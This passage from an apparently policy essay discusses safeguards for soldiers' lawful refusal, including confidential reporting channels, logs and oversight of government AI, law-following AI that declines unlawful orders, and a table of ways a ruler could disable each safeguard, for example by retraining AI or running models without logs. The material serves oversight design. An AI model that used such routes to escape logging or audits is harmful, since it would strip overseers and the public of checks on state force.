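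A channel of this kind breaks soldiers' isolation only if they learn what others have reported. Suppose the commissioner announced that 60 soldiers in one brigade had questioned the same order. The brigade would learn that it had objectors, but not who they were. An outside body could check the number, which nobody could do with Reza Pahlavi's claim of 50,000 secret supporters in Iran's forces. But the announcement could backfire if only three soldiers had dared to write, because the others might conclude that the rest were loyal. And if software on soldiers' phones recorded who contacted the commissioner, that record would serve as a list of suspects.

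### Rules for the government's own AI

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) addresses the worry that governments will use powerful AI in the military, intelligence and policing, where outside checks are already weak. For the United States, it proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use, which the law would treat as federal records. Software would automatically flag suspicious AI behavior to oversight bodies, such as congressional committees or courts like those that oversee foreign intelligence surveillance. National security whistleblowers would be able to speak to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, would get more capacity to examine national security systems.

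Where an army monitors its soldiers, the logs of its monitoring software may matter most for protecting lawful refusal. A log could show that someone asked the software which officers would object to clearing a square. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, since they produce records as they work. But the company that supplied the software often couldn't report the search, because government contracts frequently require it to retain no data. A record of the search would also contain the officers' names. The safest arrangement might be for an outside body to hold the record of who searched and why, with the results sealed unless it opens an investigation.

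Only a Defense Department directive now governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and the department could rescind it at any time. Proposed rules would limit how much autonomous force one person may command, require several people to authorize its use, and restrict where the weapons operate. Congress could attach such rules to the defense and intelligence bills it has to pass every year. Some rules may slow the adoption of AI, and the proposals favor those that would reduce capability only slightly.

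Developers could also train government AI systems to follow the law and not just instructions, an approach called law-following AI. If the law forbids political screening, such a system would decline to list the soldiers most likely to refuse an order to fire on protesters, but it would produce the list if the law allows it.

Forethought leaves several questions open, including which laws such systems should have to follow and how they should decide whether an action is likely to break them. South Korea's experience suggests that the second question is hard. A system that refused only when nearly certain of a violation might have helped the army that night, as the eight acquitted officers did. If a slight doubt were enough, it would obstruct lawful orders in real emergencies. As a middle course, a system could ask for a second official's approval and notify an oversight body before doing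 anything irreversible.

Refusal would also spread differently among machines than among soldiers. Copies of the same system, given the same order, would probably all decide the same way, without waiting for another to go first. An unlawful operation would then be stopped everywhere at once or not at all, depending on how good their shared rule was. This is a reason to buy systems from several independent suppliers, as Forethought recommended in its 2025 report on coups.

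### The case for watching soldiers

Armies have good reasons to watch people who have weapons and secrets. Jack Teixeira, a US Air National Guardsman, shared classified documents in an online chat group for months before his arrest in 2023, even though his superiors had warned him about looking at material he had no need to see. A German court convicted an army officer in 2022 of planning an attack while posing as a Syrian refugee. Few people would want a law that stopped an army from investigating such men.

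These cases justify investigating people when there is some evidence against them. They are a weaker argument for reading everyone's messages, because spies are so rare that most alerts would be false alarms. Reading everyone's messages would also isolate soldiers who had done nothing wrong.

Discipline also protects civilians. During the martial law operation, South Korea's army chief forbade the special forces to use tasers and blank rounds, and the court that sentenced him counted this in his favor (최, 2026, *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*). The order protected the crowd only because soldiers obeyed it. Soldiers who feel free to choose which orders to follow may also ignore an order to hold fire.

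The hardest objection is that protecting refusal could also help coups. Private conversation, trust between units and confidence that others will join are as useful to plotters as to soldiers who refuse to shoot. Forethought recommends privacy tools that help citizens coordinate, but admits that the same tools can shield collusion. The law can partly separate the two cases by protecting soldiers who decline to act, but not anyone who moves troops or weapons without orders. But inaction can also help a coup, as when a battalion refuses to defend a parliament against plotters. Protection therefore has to depend on whether the order was unlawful, which brings back the problem of knowing that in time.

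### What a ruler could switch off

A ruler determined to use force could disable many of these safeguards, though some would take longer than others.

| Safeguard | How a ruler could disable it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on political screening | Call the screening counterintelligence | Outside audits of whom the software flags |
| Review of dismissals | Delay hearings or ignore rulings | Freezing the dismissal until the review ends |
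| Right to refuse | Suspend it by emergency decree | A rule that soldiers already know by heart |
| Vote in parliament | Block the building or arrest members | Emergency powers that lapse without a vote |
| Confidential channel | Cut the connection or seize the files | A body outside the executive that keeps few names |
| Logs of AI use | Use a system that keeps none | Automatic copies held by the legislature |
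| Law-following AI | Retrain the system or replace it | Several suppliers who control their own models |

Forethought conceded in 2025 that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed protections on the way to seizing power. It argued that one person could not remove others, such as government oversight and terms of service that the supplier enforces technically. That may be too optimistic about the terms of service, because a ruler who only wants to sort soldiers' messages doesn't need the best model and could switch to a weaker one that runs on his own computers. Oversight can also fail without anyone abolishing it. According to the 2026 proposals, Congress would have more incentive to supervise the president if the other party controlled it, which implies less supervision when his own party does.

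A ruler can't easily make soldiers forget a rule they have learned. If he suspends the rule about the Assembly an hour before he sends troops there, they have reason to ask why, and they might take the suspension as a sign that he expects refusals. Iran's authorities published and then deleted a warning that Guardsmen could have read the same way.

In Iran, the authorities can already do almost everything listed in the middle column of the table. Legal safeguards are therefore most useful in countries where courts and parliaments still act independently, and a legislature has to adopt them before it needs them. South Korea changed its Martial Law Act seven months after the crisis, when it was still fresh in the minds of the lawmakers who had climbed the Assembly's walls. The right to refuse still exists only in draft, and in Gallup Korea polls the share of South Koreans who call the events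 of that night an insurrection has since fallen from 71 to 57 percent.
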